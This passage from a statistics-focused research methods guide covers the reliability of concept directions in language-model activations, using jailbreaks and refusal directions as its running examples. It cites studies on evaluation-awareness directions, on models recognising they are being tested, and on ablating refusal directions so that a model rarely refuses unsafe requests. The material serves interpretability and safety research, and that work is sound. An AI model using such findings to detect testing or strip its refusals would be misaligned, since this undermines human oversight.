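Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* for a direction that separates pleased messages from annoyed ones. They had 100 pairs of messages in each of three languages, with four pairs on each of 25 topics. They chose a layer using ten of the topics and measured stability on the other fifteen. They split these fifteen 100 times into groups of seven and eight, keeping all four pairs on a topic together. Across four models, the average cosine was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba.

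Every split uses the same prompts, so the range over splits is not a confidence interval. To estimate how much the result might change with new material, Said and colleagues left out one topic at a time and recalculated the average, a method called the jackknife. A bootstrap draws some prompts more than once, and copies of a prompt that land in both halves make the halves look more alike. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) avoided this in a study of human ratings by splitting the raters into halves 10,000 times and resampling only the scenes they had rated. Its intervals therefore reflect variation from both the rater splits and the scenes, and no rater appears in both halves of a split.

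### The cosine to expect

Each half gives the true difference between the class means plus an error:

d_A = δ + e_A and d_B = δ + e_B.

Here δ is the difference that the researcher would find with unlimited prompts of the same kind, and S is its squared length. Let T be the total variance of the activations, found by adding up the variances of all coordinates within the harmful class and within the harmless class. An average over m independent prompts has 1/m of the variance of a single prompt, so with m prompts per class in each half, the squared length of each error averages T/m.

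Multiplying out the dot product gives

d_A · d_B = δ · δ + δ · e_B + e_A · δ + e_A · e_B.

The last three terms average zero because the errors are independent of each other and have no preferred direction, which leaves S. The squared length of each estimate averages S + T/m. The expected cosine is therefore about

r = S / (S + T/m).

The full sample has 2m prompts per class, which halves the error term. Two directions that each came from a full sample would have an expected cosine of R = S / (S + T/2m). Nobody has a second full sample, but the formula for r can be rearranged to T/m = S(1 − r)/r. Substituting this into R gives the Spearman-Brown correction:

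R = 2r / (1 + r).

R is the reliability of the full-sample direction. The full-sample direction should lie closer to the true direction than to another estimate, because the true direction has no error. The dot product of the full-sample and true directions averages S, and their lengths are about √(S + T/2m) and √S, so the expected cosine between them is √R.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) illustrates this last point. It split survey respondents into random halves 1,000 times and applied the same two formulas to correlations. On one measure, a language model's predictions correlated with half of the respondents at 0.47, although the two halves correlated with each other at 0.35. This is possible because the predictions contain no sampling noise of their own.

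As an example, suppose that S is 4, T is 200 and the researcher has 40 prompts per class, or 20 in each half. Then r is 4/(4 + 10), or 0.29. The corrected value is 0.44, and the expected cosine with the true direction is 0.67. More prompts would help as follows:

| Prompts per class | Split-half cosine | Corrected value | Expected cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
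| 40 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 450 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With 40 prompts per class, the squared length of the estimated direction averages 9, and 5 of that is error.

A pilot can show how many prompts the main experiment needs, because R/(1 − R) grows in proportion to the number of prompts. In the results of Said and colleagues, the most stable English direction had a cosine of 0.87, so about 10 topics would have been enough for a corrected value of 0.9. The least stable Yoruba direction had a cosine of 0.10 and would have needed about 600. The number of prompts used in another paper is a poor guide because concepts, languages and models differ so much.

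The corrected value can also be calculated without any splitting. The squared length of the full-sample direction averages S + T/n, where n is the number of prompts per class, so

R ≈ 1 − (T/n) / ‖d‖².

In the example this is 1 − 5/9, or 0.44 again. If the two methods disagree by much, the prompts are probably not independent.

The derivation assumes that the errors in the two halves are independent and that both halves come from the same population of prompts. The approximation works best when the noise is spread over many dimensions. The "true direction" is only the average difference for the kind of prompts the researcher sampled, so a flaw shared by all of them, such as harmful prompts always being longer, does not lower the cosine.

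This correction does not work for a cosine below zero, because a negative reliability has no real square root. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026), which scores people's mental states from their written answers, treats reliability as undefined in such cases. In a preregistered experiment, a median at or below zero should fail the gate.

### How the two halves can agree by accident

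Templates are the most common problem. Suppose the 40 prompts in each class are four variants of each of ten templates, and half of the variance T comes from differences between templates. If each half receives two variants of every template, both estimates contain the same template errors. The expected cosine is then 0.74, and it would be 0.67 even if harmful and harmless prompts did not differ. Keeping all variants of a template in the same half gives 0.14, which is lower than the 0.29 in the table because ten templates provide less information than 40 unrelated prompts. If each harmful request has a harmless twin, both should also go in the same half.

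Both halves of the harmful prompts can also share one harmless set. Raju (2026) did something similar in *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses*, where the direction is the average shift in gene activity after researchers alter a gene. The analysis split the altered cells into halves 50 times but measured both shifts from the same control average. This probably had little effect, because there were up to 5,000 control cells and at most 100 altered cells per gene. Sharing matters more when there are few prompts. If the two classes have equal variance in the worked example, the directions from two groups of 20 harmful prompts, measured against the same 40 harmless ones, would have an expected cosine of 0.57. With no true difference between the classes, the expected cosine would still be 0.33.

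Reusing the estimation prompts in the main experiment causes a different error, because each prompt shifts the estimated direction slightly towards itself. In the worked example, the two classes differ by about 3 units along the direction on the prompts used to estimate it, but by only 1.3 units on new prompts. This error could produce a false finding in a jailbreak experiment. Suppose the researcher estimates a harm direction from plain requests and then compares those requests with their framed versions. Each plain request has a projection about 0.8 units too high. If the framing changes a request's incidental features but not its harmfulness, much of that excess disappears, and the framing seems to have weakened the harm signal.

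Choosing the layer with the highest split-half cosine also inflates that cosine, so Said and colleagues chose the layer using separate topics. To test how much the choice of topics mattered, they repeated the analysis with twenty different divisions of the 25 topics. For the smallest Gemma 4 model on Yoruba, the cosine ranged from −0.12 to 0.28. For the largest on English, with activations averaged over all tokens, the main analysis gave 0.47, the lowest of the twenty results, whose median was 0.72. With so few topics, the cosine therefore still depends a good deal on which ones are set aside for choosing the layer.

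Stability also depends on how the direction is estimated, so a stability figure applies only to the exact method that produced it. Said and colleagues also trained a logistic probe on each half of the topics and treated its weights as a direction. The difference in means was more stable than the probe's weights in all 23 comparisons. Reading the activations at the last token gave more stable directions than averaging over tokens for English and Hausa, but not consistently for Yoruba.

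### What counts as a high cosine

Good classification does not show that a direction is stable. The smallest Gemma 4 model had a cosine of 0.10 on Yoruba, but a probe at the same layer correctly identified the sentiment of 62.5% of new messages, compared with 50% for guessing.

The gap can in principle be much larger than this. Suppose the noise in the worked example is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. Each class then has a standard deviation of about 0.16 along any one dimension, while the class averages lie 1.3 units apart along the estimated direction. That direction would classify new prompts almost perfectly, although its split-half cosine is 0.29. Many different directions separate the classes well, so accuracy is weak evidence of which one the researcher has found.

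A cosine is usually compared with chance. The cosine between two unrelated random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.29 would be about 18 standard deviations above chance. It would still be too low for most uses, because a cosine above chance shows only that the two halves have something in common.

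The benchmark of 1/√d is also usually too low, since activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions they effectively use. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes of the activations, it equals

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

The ratio is k if k axes have equal variance and the rest have none, and it is close to 1 if one axis has nearly all the variance. The cosine between two random vectors with the same pattern of variance as the activations has a standard deviation of about one over the square root of this ratio.

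Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured the ratio in four open models at the token just before the answer begins, where researchers often read a refusal direction, and found values between 8.6 and 14.7. In the three models also measured at the request's tokens, the ratio there was between about 27 and 97. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had a ratio of 14.7 just before the answer, so the standard deviation of a chance cosine at that token is about 0.26, not 0.016.

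At such a position, the worked example's 0.29 would be almost uninformative. If the noise were spread evenly over about 15 dimensions, the cosine from a single split would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 across different sets of 80 prompts. Taking the median over many splits would reduce this only to about 0.15, because all the splits use the same prompts.

A matched null replaces the rule of thumb with a calculated threshold. The researcher draws many pairs of random vectors with the same covariance as the activations (the same variances along the same axes) and finds the absolute cosine that only 5% of the pairs exceed. For OLMo-3 at the token before the answer, this threshold was 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson compared the model's refusal direction there with a direction for approving or disapproving moral judgments and found a cosine of 0.10. This is well within the range expected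 under the matched null, though it would look like a clear overlap if measured against 1/√d, at more than six standard deviations above chance. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low value as active separation between the two directions, but this seems too strong, because about a third of random pairs would have been at least as close to perpendicular.

Shuffling the labels gives a more direct null for split-half stability. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "harmful" and "harmless", keeping templates together, then runs the entire procedure and records the median cosine. After 1,000 shuffles, a direction shows some stability only if its own median cosine exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled medians.

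Either null can fail if a few coordinates have very large values. In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance at the request's tokens, and in Llama-3.1-8B another accounted for 32%. Two random vectors drawn with such a covariance can lie along nearly the same line. The 95th percentile of their absolute cosines was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3, whose largest coordinate had 1.4% of the variance. The same problem affects real directions. If one axis dominates completely, two estimates that contain only noise will have a cosine close to 1 or −1, so a single split can suggest perfect stability by chance.

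Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing directions and nulls. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. In OLMo-3, which didn't have the problem, the change didn't affect the conclusions. Another remedy is to remove every coordinate with more than 5% of the variance. The two remedies led to opposite conclusions in one analysis of Qwen, and Reblitz-Richardson advises changing the token position or the prompt format in such cases. The dominant coordinate may also be absent elsewhere in the same model, as it was in Llama at the token before the answer, so the researcher should check the position the experiment will use.

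Rescaling the activations changes the direction, and therefore S and T. The plan should state whether the experiment uses raw or rescaled activations, and the researcher should measure stability using the same version.

The stability a direction needs, beyond exceeding the null, depends on its use. If the corrected stability is R, an estimate of length 1 has a component of √R along the true direction and √(1 − R) perpendicular to it. With R = 0.44, these are 0.67 and 0.75, so the error is larger than the signal. With 0.9 they are 0.95 and 0.32, and with 0.99 they are 0.99 and 0.10. A researcher who wants to detect a small change in projection, in a model whose activations also move in many other ways, has good reason to require 0.9 or more. A lower value may be enough for a rough steering experiment. The gate could read: "If the corrected median over 1,000 splits is below 0.9, or the uncorrected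 median does not exceed the 95th percentile for shuffled labels, the hypothesis is not tested."

### Correcting the comparison of two directions

Noise also lowers the cosine between two different directions. Suppose a researcher estimates one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, with reliabilities R₁ and R₂. If their errors are independent, the errors add nothing to the dot product on average, but they make both vectors longer. The observed cosine is then about √(R₁R₂) times the true one, so the correction is

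corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(R₁R₂).

Two estimates of the same direction, each with a reliability of 0.44, would have an observed cosine of only about 0.44. Without correcting for reliability, a researcher might conclude that a model represents two concepts separately when it does not distinguish them.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used this correction to test whether OLMo-3-7B has its refusal direction before it is trained as a chat assistant. The study took the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests in the base model as a possible precursor of refusal, and compared it with the chat model's refusal direction at the same layer. The cosine was 0.155, with a 95% interval of 0.147 to 0.162.

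Noise in the estimates does not explain this low cosine. Over 200 splits of 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, each direction had a reliability of 0.99 after the Spearman-Brown correction, and correcting the cosine for unreliability gave 0.156. If the reliabilities had been 0.44, the same observed cosine would have implied a true cosine of about 0.35. This direction also seems to need far fewer prompts than the one in the worked example, since the Spearman-Brown formula implies a reliability of about 0.9 with only 40 prompts per class.

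The study used the same prompts in both models, so the errors may not have been independent. An unusual prompt could push both directions the same way and raise the cosine. With reliabilities of 0.99 this hardly matters, because shared errors could change the cosine by at most about 0.01.

It is harder to say whether 0.155 is a lot or a little. Reblitz-Richardson compares it with several reference values:

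| Reference | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions | 0.012 |
| 95th percentile of the matched null | 0.070 |
| Base precursor and chat refusal direction | 0.155 |
| The study's threshold for an already formed direction | 0.50 |
| Moral directions, late in the base model's training | 0.999 |

The paper concludes that the base model has a weak precursor of the refusal direction and that later training builds most of that direction. Over 13 late checkpoints of the base model, the precursor settled into its final form, while its cosine with the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

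The matched null of 0.070 is much lower than the 0.41 for pairs of random vectors at the same token in the chat model. This is probably because the matched null compares random vectors with one fixed direction, the chat model's refusal direction, and activations vary very little along it. The matched null is reasonable for testing whether the precursor points towards the refusal direction. But 0.155 would be unremarkable against the null for random pairs, so a plan must specify which null it uses.

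The fair comparison for 0.155 is 0.757 rather than 0.999, because the 0.999 describes training within the base model. The first stage of chat training rotated the moral directions by about 40 degrees, which lowered their cosine with the base model's directions to 0.757. If training rotates much of what a model represents, that general rotation may explain some of the gap between the precursor and the refusal direction. The gap between 0.155 and 0.757 is still large, so the main conclusion holds.

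The same correction can rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation without producing a corrected estimate. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text in a prompt changes language models' answers to each question, and found that these effects were almost uncorrelated between models. On one benchmark, all eight models had a reliability of at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as 0.22 or more. Noise alone could not explain values near zero.

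In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) adjusted the benchmark instead of the observed cosine. They asked four models to classify 768 patients as having a high or low risk of diabetes. Each prompt stated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. They computed one direction for the change from "2 times worse" to "20 times worse" when missed cases were the costlier error, and another for the same change when false alarms were. A model that used the costs correctly should shift towards "high" when missed cases became worse and towards "low" when false alarms did. If its representations mirrored these shifts, the cosine between the two directions would be near −1. If the model represented only the size of the number, the cosine would be near 1.

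Because of noise, even two estimates of the same direction would have a cosine below 1. Liu and colleagues therefore split the patients into halves, estimated the direction for one kind of error from each half, and used the cosine between these estimates as a ceiling. In the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between the missed-case and false-alarm directions was close to this ceiling, but it fell to around 0.8 in later layers. The model apparently represented the larger number in much the same way whichever error it applied to.

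This ceiling is slightly too low. The two directions came from all the patients in each training set, but the ceiling came from only half of them, and the paper reports no Spearman-Brown correction. If the halves agreed at 0.90, the proper ceiling would be 0.95. That difference would matter to a claim that the two directions are identical, but it doesn't affect the finding that they are far from opposite.

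Shared material can also raise a cosine above its supposed ceiling. In the clinical study, both directions came from the same patients, whereas the halves contained different patients. Said and colleagues translated Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, and calculated the highest cosine that noise should allow between directions from the original and back-translated messages. All 15 comparisons exceeded it, probably because the two sets of messages shared their topics and much of their wording. Said and colleagues therefore do not treat the calculated value as a strict upper limit.

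A researcher can avoid the problem by estimating the harmfulness direction from one half of the prompts and the refusal direction from the other, then averaging their cosine over many splits. The corrected cosine is this average divided by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the uncorrected split-half cosines of the two directions. The uncorrected values are used because both directions now come from half-samples. When r₁ and r₂ are low, the corrected cosine becomes erratic and can exceed 1, so the report should also give the observed cosine.

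## What a stable direction does and does not show

A split-half cosine near 1 shows that another sample of the same kind of prompts would give nearly the same direction. It does not show that differently written prompts would give that direction, that the direction represents harmfulness, or that it affects what the model does. A direction can pass a test for one of these properties and fail tests for the others, so each needs its own test.

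| Property | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Would more prompts of the same kind give this direction? | Split-half cosine |
| Agreement across prompt sets | Would differently written prompts give it? | Cosine between directions from separately written sets |
| Meaning | Does it represent harmfulness, or something that tends to accompany it? | Prompts matched on length and format, and cases where the possible meanings come apart |
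| Causal effect | Does it influence behaviour? | Adding or removing the direction, compared with control directions |

### Why a null result needs a stable direction

Suppose a jailbreak shifts activations by s units along the true harm direction. An estimate with reliability R has a component of only √R along that direction, so the measured shift averages √R × s if the estimate's error is unrelated to the jailbreak.

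In the previous section's worked example, 40 prompts per class gave a reliability of 0.44, and the true class averages were 2 units apart. A jailbreak that removes half of this gap causes a shift of 1 unit, but the researcher would measure about 0.67. If the smallest effect of interest is 0.9 units and the 90% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.82, the researcher following the rule will report a negligible effect, even though the true shift is larger than 0.9. Testing more prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. With a reliability of 0.1, the measured shift would be about 0.32, so a finding of no change along the direction might only mean that the direction was badly estimated.

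This problem affects positive results less. If a clear shift appears on new prompts despite the noise, the true shift is probably larger than the measured one. A plan could therefore require more stability to call a result "negligible" than to call it "supported".

The researcher can also correct for the shrinkage by dividing the interval by √R, which gives 0.78 to 1.23 and changes the verdict to inconclusive. Alternatively, the researcher can report the shift as a share of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, measured along the same estimated direction. On new prompts that gap shrinks too, from 2 units to 1.33, so the share is still 50%. On the prompts used to estimate the direction, the gap would be about 3 units, and the shift would look like only 22% of it.

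Noise can also create an effect if the test reuses prompts from the estimation, as the previous section explained. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, provide figures that show the size of this bias in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote five prompt sets, each with 11 harmless requests, 11 harmful ones and a jailbreak version of each harmful one, and measured the cosine between the activations and a refusal direction:

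| Prompts used to estimate the direction | Harmful requests | Jailbreak versions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same set | 0.351 | 0.246 | 0.104 |
| Another set | 0.334 | 0.240 | 0.094 |

Reusing the prompts made the fall about 11% larger. This bias is small, but the direction was unusually stable, and the bias would probably have been larger with a noisier one.

An error in the estimated direction can produce a false positive even on new prompts, and testing more of them doesn't help because the same error affects them all. A jailbreak changes other things besides harmfulness, such as length and style, and the error may overlap with those changes. Suppose those changes move the activations by 10 units at right angles to the true harm direction. If the movement and the error are both spread over 4,096 dimensions, the overlap will typically add or subtract about 0.12 units. If both are confined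 to the same 15 or so dimensions, it will be about 1.9 units, which is more than the effect the researcher is looking for. To see how large such accidental shifts can be, the researcher can estimate 1,000 directions with shuffled labels and measure the jailbreak's shift along each.

### Stable directions with the wrong meaning

Split-half stability cannot detect a confound that both halves share, such as prompt length. Suppose the true difference between the classes is the sum of two perpendicular vectors, one for harmfulness with squared length 1 and one for prompt length with squared length 3. As the researcher adds prompts, the split-half cosine approaches 1, but the cosine between the estimated direction and the harmfulness vector approaches only 0.5. A role-play framing that adds 200 words could move the projection onto the estimated direction without affecting how the model represents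 harm.

Wording can have the same effect. Several groups have estimated a direction for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by comparing prompts that announce a test with prompts that resemble ordinary use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six introductions of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, using the same tasks after both introductions in a pair. Across ten open models, the average cosine was 0.9995 between directions from the same pair but different tasks, and 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees) between directions from different pairs.

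The first figure is so high because the same task follows both introductions, so most of the task's contribution cancels in the subtraction. The direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from all the tasks. Splitting the tasks into halves therefore tested almost nothing, since every half had the same introductions. The split should have put different wordings of the introductions in different halves. For the same reason, variants of a template should stay in the same half.

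The choice of introductions also changed whether scores rose or fell with model size. Noël used each of the 36 directions to score four Qwen2.5 models and correlated the scores with model size. The correlations ran from −0.99 to 0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall inside this range. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for a given pair of introductions was fairly repeatable. Slopes from separate halves of the test prompts correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after the Spearman-Brown correction.

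Noël's first rule for repeatability required the sign of the trend to agree between halves at least 75% of the time, and the result was 70%. Noël then changed the rule to require 90% agreement among the quarter of pairs with the steepest trends, which passed at 98%. Noël discloses that the new threshold was set after seeing the result, and bases the paper's final conclusion on the correlation between slopes instead.

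The prompts were also confounded, because the "test" class consisted of artificial multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary use" class of real user requests. A classifier that used only which words each prompt contained separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.993, meaning it would rank a random test prompt above a random ordinary one 99.3% of the time. The most useful words included "choice" for tests and "write" for ordinary requests. On a standard set of harmful and harmless requests, word counts also gave an AUROC of 0.993, and prompt length alone gave 0.80. A high score on such prompts is therefore weak evidence that a direction tracks anything other than vocabulary or length, although these results do not prove that it tracks either.

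Noël also ran a control with shuffled labels (a label-permutation control). The score in this field is the absolute difference between the AUROC and 0.5, taken at the layer where it is largest. Even a meaningless direction can score well, because the best of dozens of layers is used and an AUROC below 0.5 counts as much as one above it. When Noël repeated one earlier study's method with shuffled labels, using four models and two prompt formats, the average scores were 70% to 116% of the published ones.

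Noël then applied the control to 11 combinations of a model and a concept, either evaluation awareness or refusal. Only 3 of the 11 exceeded the shuffled average by at least two standard deviations. The median was 1.8, so a slightly lower threshold would have passed at least 6. If none of the directions carried information, fewer than one of the 11 would pass on average, so some of them probably do contain a signal. The refusal scores were also close to their maximum, which limited how far they could exceed the control. But for most individual models, the published kind of score isn't enough to establish that the direction contains a signal.

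A direction that beats shuffled labels may still track the wrong property. If the harmful prompts are longer than the harmless ones, shuffling the labels breaks the link with length as well as with harm, so a direction that tracks only length would pass easily. The researcher therefore needs harmful and harmless prompts of similar length, format and vocabulary. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, the test should also include harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. On these requests, the direction should track the content if it represents harmfulness and the model's response if it represents refusal.

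### Agreement across prompt sets

Huang and colleagues' five prompt sets produced much better agreement than Noël's introductions. Across the ten pairs of sets, the refusal directions had a mean cosine of 0.939 (range 0.888 to 0.974). Noise lowers the cosine between sets, so a mean this high implies that each direction, computed from only 11 prompts per class, had a reliability of roughly 0.94 or more.

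The figure covers one model, one token position and layers 22 to 30, and all five sets followed the same design. Prompts in a different style, in another language or about other kinds of harm might give a different direction. The figure also provides little evidence of what the direction represents, and Huang and colleagues do not assume that their direction separates refusal from the recognition of harm.

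For harmful requests, two modified versions of the same Llama model had almost the same average cosine with the direction, 0.064 and 0.074, but in a separate test one complied with 94% of harmful requests and the other with 28%. One possible explanation is that the more compliant version still recognises harm but no longer refuses. Comparing models this way worked better on average across 18 other models from three families, where a score that combined the cosines for plain and jailbreak requests, calibrated separately for each family, had a correlation of 0.93 with safe behaviour.

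Agreement can also depend on who writes the prompts. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) had two language models write contrasting texts for six concepts from identical instructions. They estimated directions in the activations of a reward model, which predicts which responses people will prefer. The split-half cosine was between 0.85 and 0.99 for each concept and writer. The cosine between the two writers' directions was 0.95 for creativity and 0.76 for confidence, but −0.25 for repetition. Noise can weaken a cosine but is very unlikely to reverse its sign when both directions are this stable. Eldagla and colleagues found nothing wrong with either set of repetition texts, so checking them by eye would not have revealed the problem.

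### Different vectors with the same scores

The same study also had the opposite problem, in which an unstable direction gave stable results. Eldagla and colleagues used data from 941 users to fit a direction that predicts which of two responses people prefer. To test its stability, they split the users into two groups and fitted a direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37. But the scores the two directions gave to new pairs of responses correlated at 0.92, and both directions predicted the second group's choices almost equally well, with accuracies of 67.0% and 67.2%.

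Repeating the fit in other ways would have hidden the difference between the vectors. Ten fits to the same data from different random starting points had an average cosine of 0.9999, and five fits to overlapping samples of the data averaged 0.86. Only the split into separate users showed how much the vector depended on whose preferences went into it.

A likely explanation is that a direction's score depends only on the dimensions in which the responses differ. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences between responses, the correlation between the scores from directions u and v is

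uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv).

This is a cosine that gives more weight to dimensions with more variance. Suppose that 37% of each vector's squared length is common to both and the other 63% is unrelated. The cosine is 0.37. If the responses vary 20 times as much along the common part as along the unrelated parts, the correlation between scores is

0.37 × 20 / (0.37 × 20 + 0.63) = 0.92.

Fitting a direction to predict choices tends to produce this pattern. Where the responses hardly vary, the data contain little information about the correct weights, so the fitted weights are noisy, but they also have little influence on the scores.

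The errors in a difference in means, by contrast, are largest in the dimensions where activations vary most, so when its vectors disagree, its scores may disagree too. Scores can also correlate simply because both directions separate harmful from harmless prompts. In the worked example, where noise is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the two half-sample directions have a cosine of 0.29. Their scores would correlate at about 0.94 over an equal mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, but at only 0.29 among the harmful prompts alone.

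If an experiment uses the direction only to score prompts, the rule should test whether directions from the two halves give similar scores. It should compare the same quantity that the verdict uses, which in a jailbreak experiment is the change in projection between the plain and framed versions of each request. The rule should check the average change as well as the correlation, because two sets of changes can correlate perfectly even when one is twice as large as the other.

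The rule should test the vectors themselves if the researcher will steer with the direction, compare it with another direction or interpret its components. Parts of the direction that hardly affect the scores can matter for these uses. They can also matter when the direction is applied to a new kind of text, which may vary in different dimensions. Eldagla and colleagues fitted one direction to each of two separate preference datasets, and the cosine between the directions was 0.03. On the second dataset, the two directions' scores correlated at 0.61, but the first direction was 60% accurate and the second was 71% accurate. A jailbreak framing is also a new kind of text, so agreement on plain requests would not be enough to show agreement on jailbreak prompts.

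### Stability and successful steering

Braun and colleagues tested steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. For each set, they took 250 pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one not, and averaged the differences in activations within the pairs. They then added this average to the model's activations on 500 test questions. Steering made the desired answer less likely in about a third of cases, ranging from 3% to 50% across the sets.

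An unstable average direction does not seem to be the main reason steering fails. Braun and colleagues report that with 200 to 500 pairs, resampled directions had cosines above 0.99. Directional agreement, the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the average of all the differences, better predicted how well steering worked. When agreement was high, steering had larger effects and failed on fewer questions. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the steering direction.

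Adding data makes the average direction more stable but does not make the individual differences agree more closely. If pairs of individual differences have an average cosine of 0.1, the formula from the previous section gives the average of 250 differences a reliability of about 0.97, and the average of 1,000 about 0.99. The individual differences still point in widely different directions, so steering every prompt with the average may work for some prompts and not others. A researcher who plans to steer should therefore report both the average cosine and the reliability.

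*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis by the same lead author, reports the same pattern in the same model and question sets, so it is not independent evidence. To measure how quickly the directions settle, it compares directions from 150 pairs with a reference direction from 500 pairs, and in most sets the cosine was above 0.95. But the 500 pairs included the 150, which raised the cosine. A cosine of 0.95 calculated this way corresponds to about 0.86 between two separate samples of 150. The 0.99 for resampled directions may be too high for the same reason, because large samples from a set of only 1,000 questions would probably overlap.

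Successful steering doesn't identify a direction either. The seven prompt styles described earlier gave Braun and colleagues very different directions that steered about equally well on average. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found something similar for refusal. They estimated directions for 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond its abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. They estimated most of the directions using the same harmless prompts for comparison, which would have made the directions look more alike than they are.

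Joad and colleagues then steered with each direction on 200 prompts, divided equally between harmful and harmless requests that the model had originally refused or accepted. Every direction increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. An increase in refusals therefore does not show that a "hate speech" direction is specific to hate speech.

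Removing a direction was more informative. Without the direction for safety refusals, the model rarely refused unsafe requests, but it still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, were outside its abilities or treated it as human. Joad and colleagues conclude that these other refusals depend partly on something else. A plan that makes a claim about one kind of refusal should therefore also test a second kind that the intervention is expected not to change.

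### Checks to put in the plan

A plan for testing whether a jailbreak weakens a harm direction could include the following checks. The cut-offs are examples, and the researcher should adjust them to the smallest effect of interest.

| Check | Example of a rule | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The corrected split-half cosine is at least 0.9, with wordings and templates kept together | The hypothesis is not tested |
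| Agreement of scores | On new requests, the average shifts from the two half-sample directions differ by less than a third of the smallest effect of interest | The hypothesis is not tested |
| Agreement across prompt sets | Directions from three separately written sets all lead to the same verdict | The report gives a verdict for each set and makes no general claim |
| Surface features | The direction separates harmful from harmless prompts that match in length, format and vocabulary | The report does not call it a harm direction |
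| Shuffled labels | The jailbreak's shift is larger than along 95% of directions from shuffled labels | The verdict cannot be "supported" |
| Causal effect | Steering changes the refusal rate by more than control directions of the same length do | The report makes no causal claim |

Three prompt sets written by one person from the same outline may share a confound, so it is better to have different people, or at least different language models, write them. The control directions for steering should include some computed from shuffled labels as well as random ones, because a random direction may point where the model's activations hardly vary.

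All the checks except steering need only one forward pass per prompt, and the researcher can reuse the saved activations for every split and shuffle. A "negligible" verdict relies most on repeatability and the agreement of scores, as well as on a positive control, which the next section covers. A "supported" verdict relies more on the checks for surface features and shuffled labels. The plan should include all four checks because nobody knows the verdict beforehand, but if time is short, the researcher can prioritize the ones that matter most for the verdict they expect.

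## Checking that the manipulation and the instrument worked

An experiment may find no effect because the intervention did not change what the researcher wanted to change, or because the instrument (the judge, probe or direction that measures the result) was too insensitive to detect an effect. Either can happen even with a stable direction and hundreds of prompts.

### From intervention to outcome

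Suppose that a researcher thinks a model refuses requests because it judges them harmful. To test this, the researcher adds a harmfulness direction to the activations while the model reads harmless requests, such as questions about cooking. The experiment relies on a chain of three steps:

1. The intervention is steering along the harmfulness direction.
2. The intended change is that the model now judges the harmless requests to be harmful.
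3. The primary outcome is the share of these requests that the model refuses.

A manipulation check measures the second step. Here, the researcher could apply the same steering in a separate conversation and ask the model whether each request is harmful, because asking in the same conversation might itself make the model refuse.

| Manipulation check | Refusals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Rose | Supported, if the rise is large enough |
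| Passed | Did not clearly rise | Negligible if the interval lies inside the band, otherwise inconclusive |
| Failed | Rose | Not tested |
| Failed | Did not clearly rise | Not tested |

If steering didn't change the model's judgement, the experiment didn't create the situation the hypothesis describes. Refusals would then stay the same whether the hypothesis was true or false.

The third row is the hardest to accept because the researcher has found an effect, but steering may have raised refusals in some other way, such as by making the requests harder for the model to understand. The researcher can report the rise as exploratory. They could also have separately registered the narrower hypothesis that adding this vector raises refusals, which would not need the check. Even in the first row, the check does not prove that the new judgement caused the refusals, because steering might have changed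 both independently.

The right check depends on the hypothesis. In an experiment on whether a jailbreak framing weakens a harm direction, the projection onto that direction is the outcome and the refusal rate is the check. If the model refuses just as often with the framing as without it, the framing isn't a working jailbreak for that model, and an unchanged projection is no evidence about how jailbreaks work.

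### Checks for common designs

| Design | Evidence that the manipulation worked |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak framing, with a projection as the outcome | The framing lowers refusals by a stated amount |
| Steering | The target behaviour changes more than it does with random directions of the same length, and the text stays coherent |
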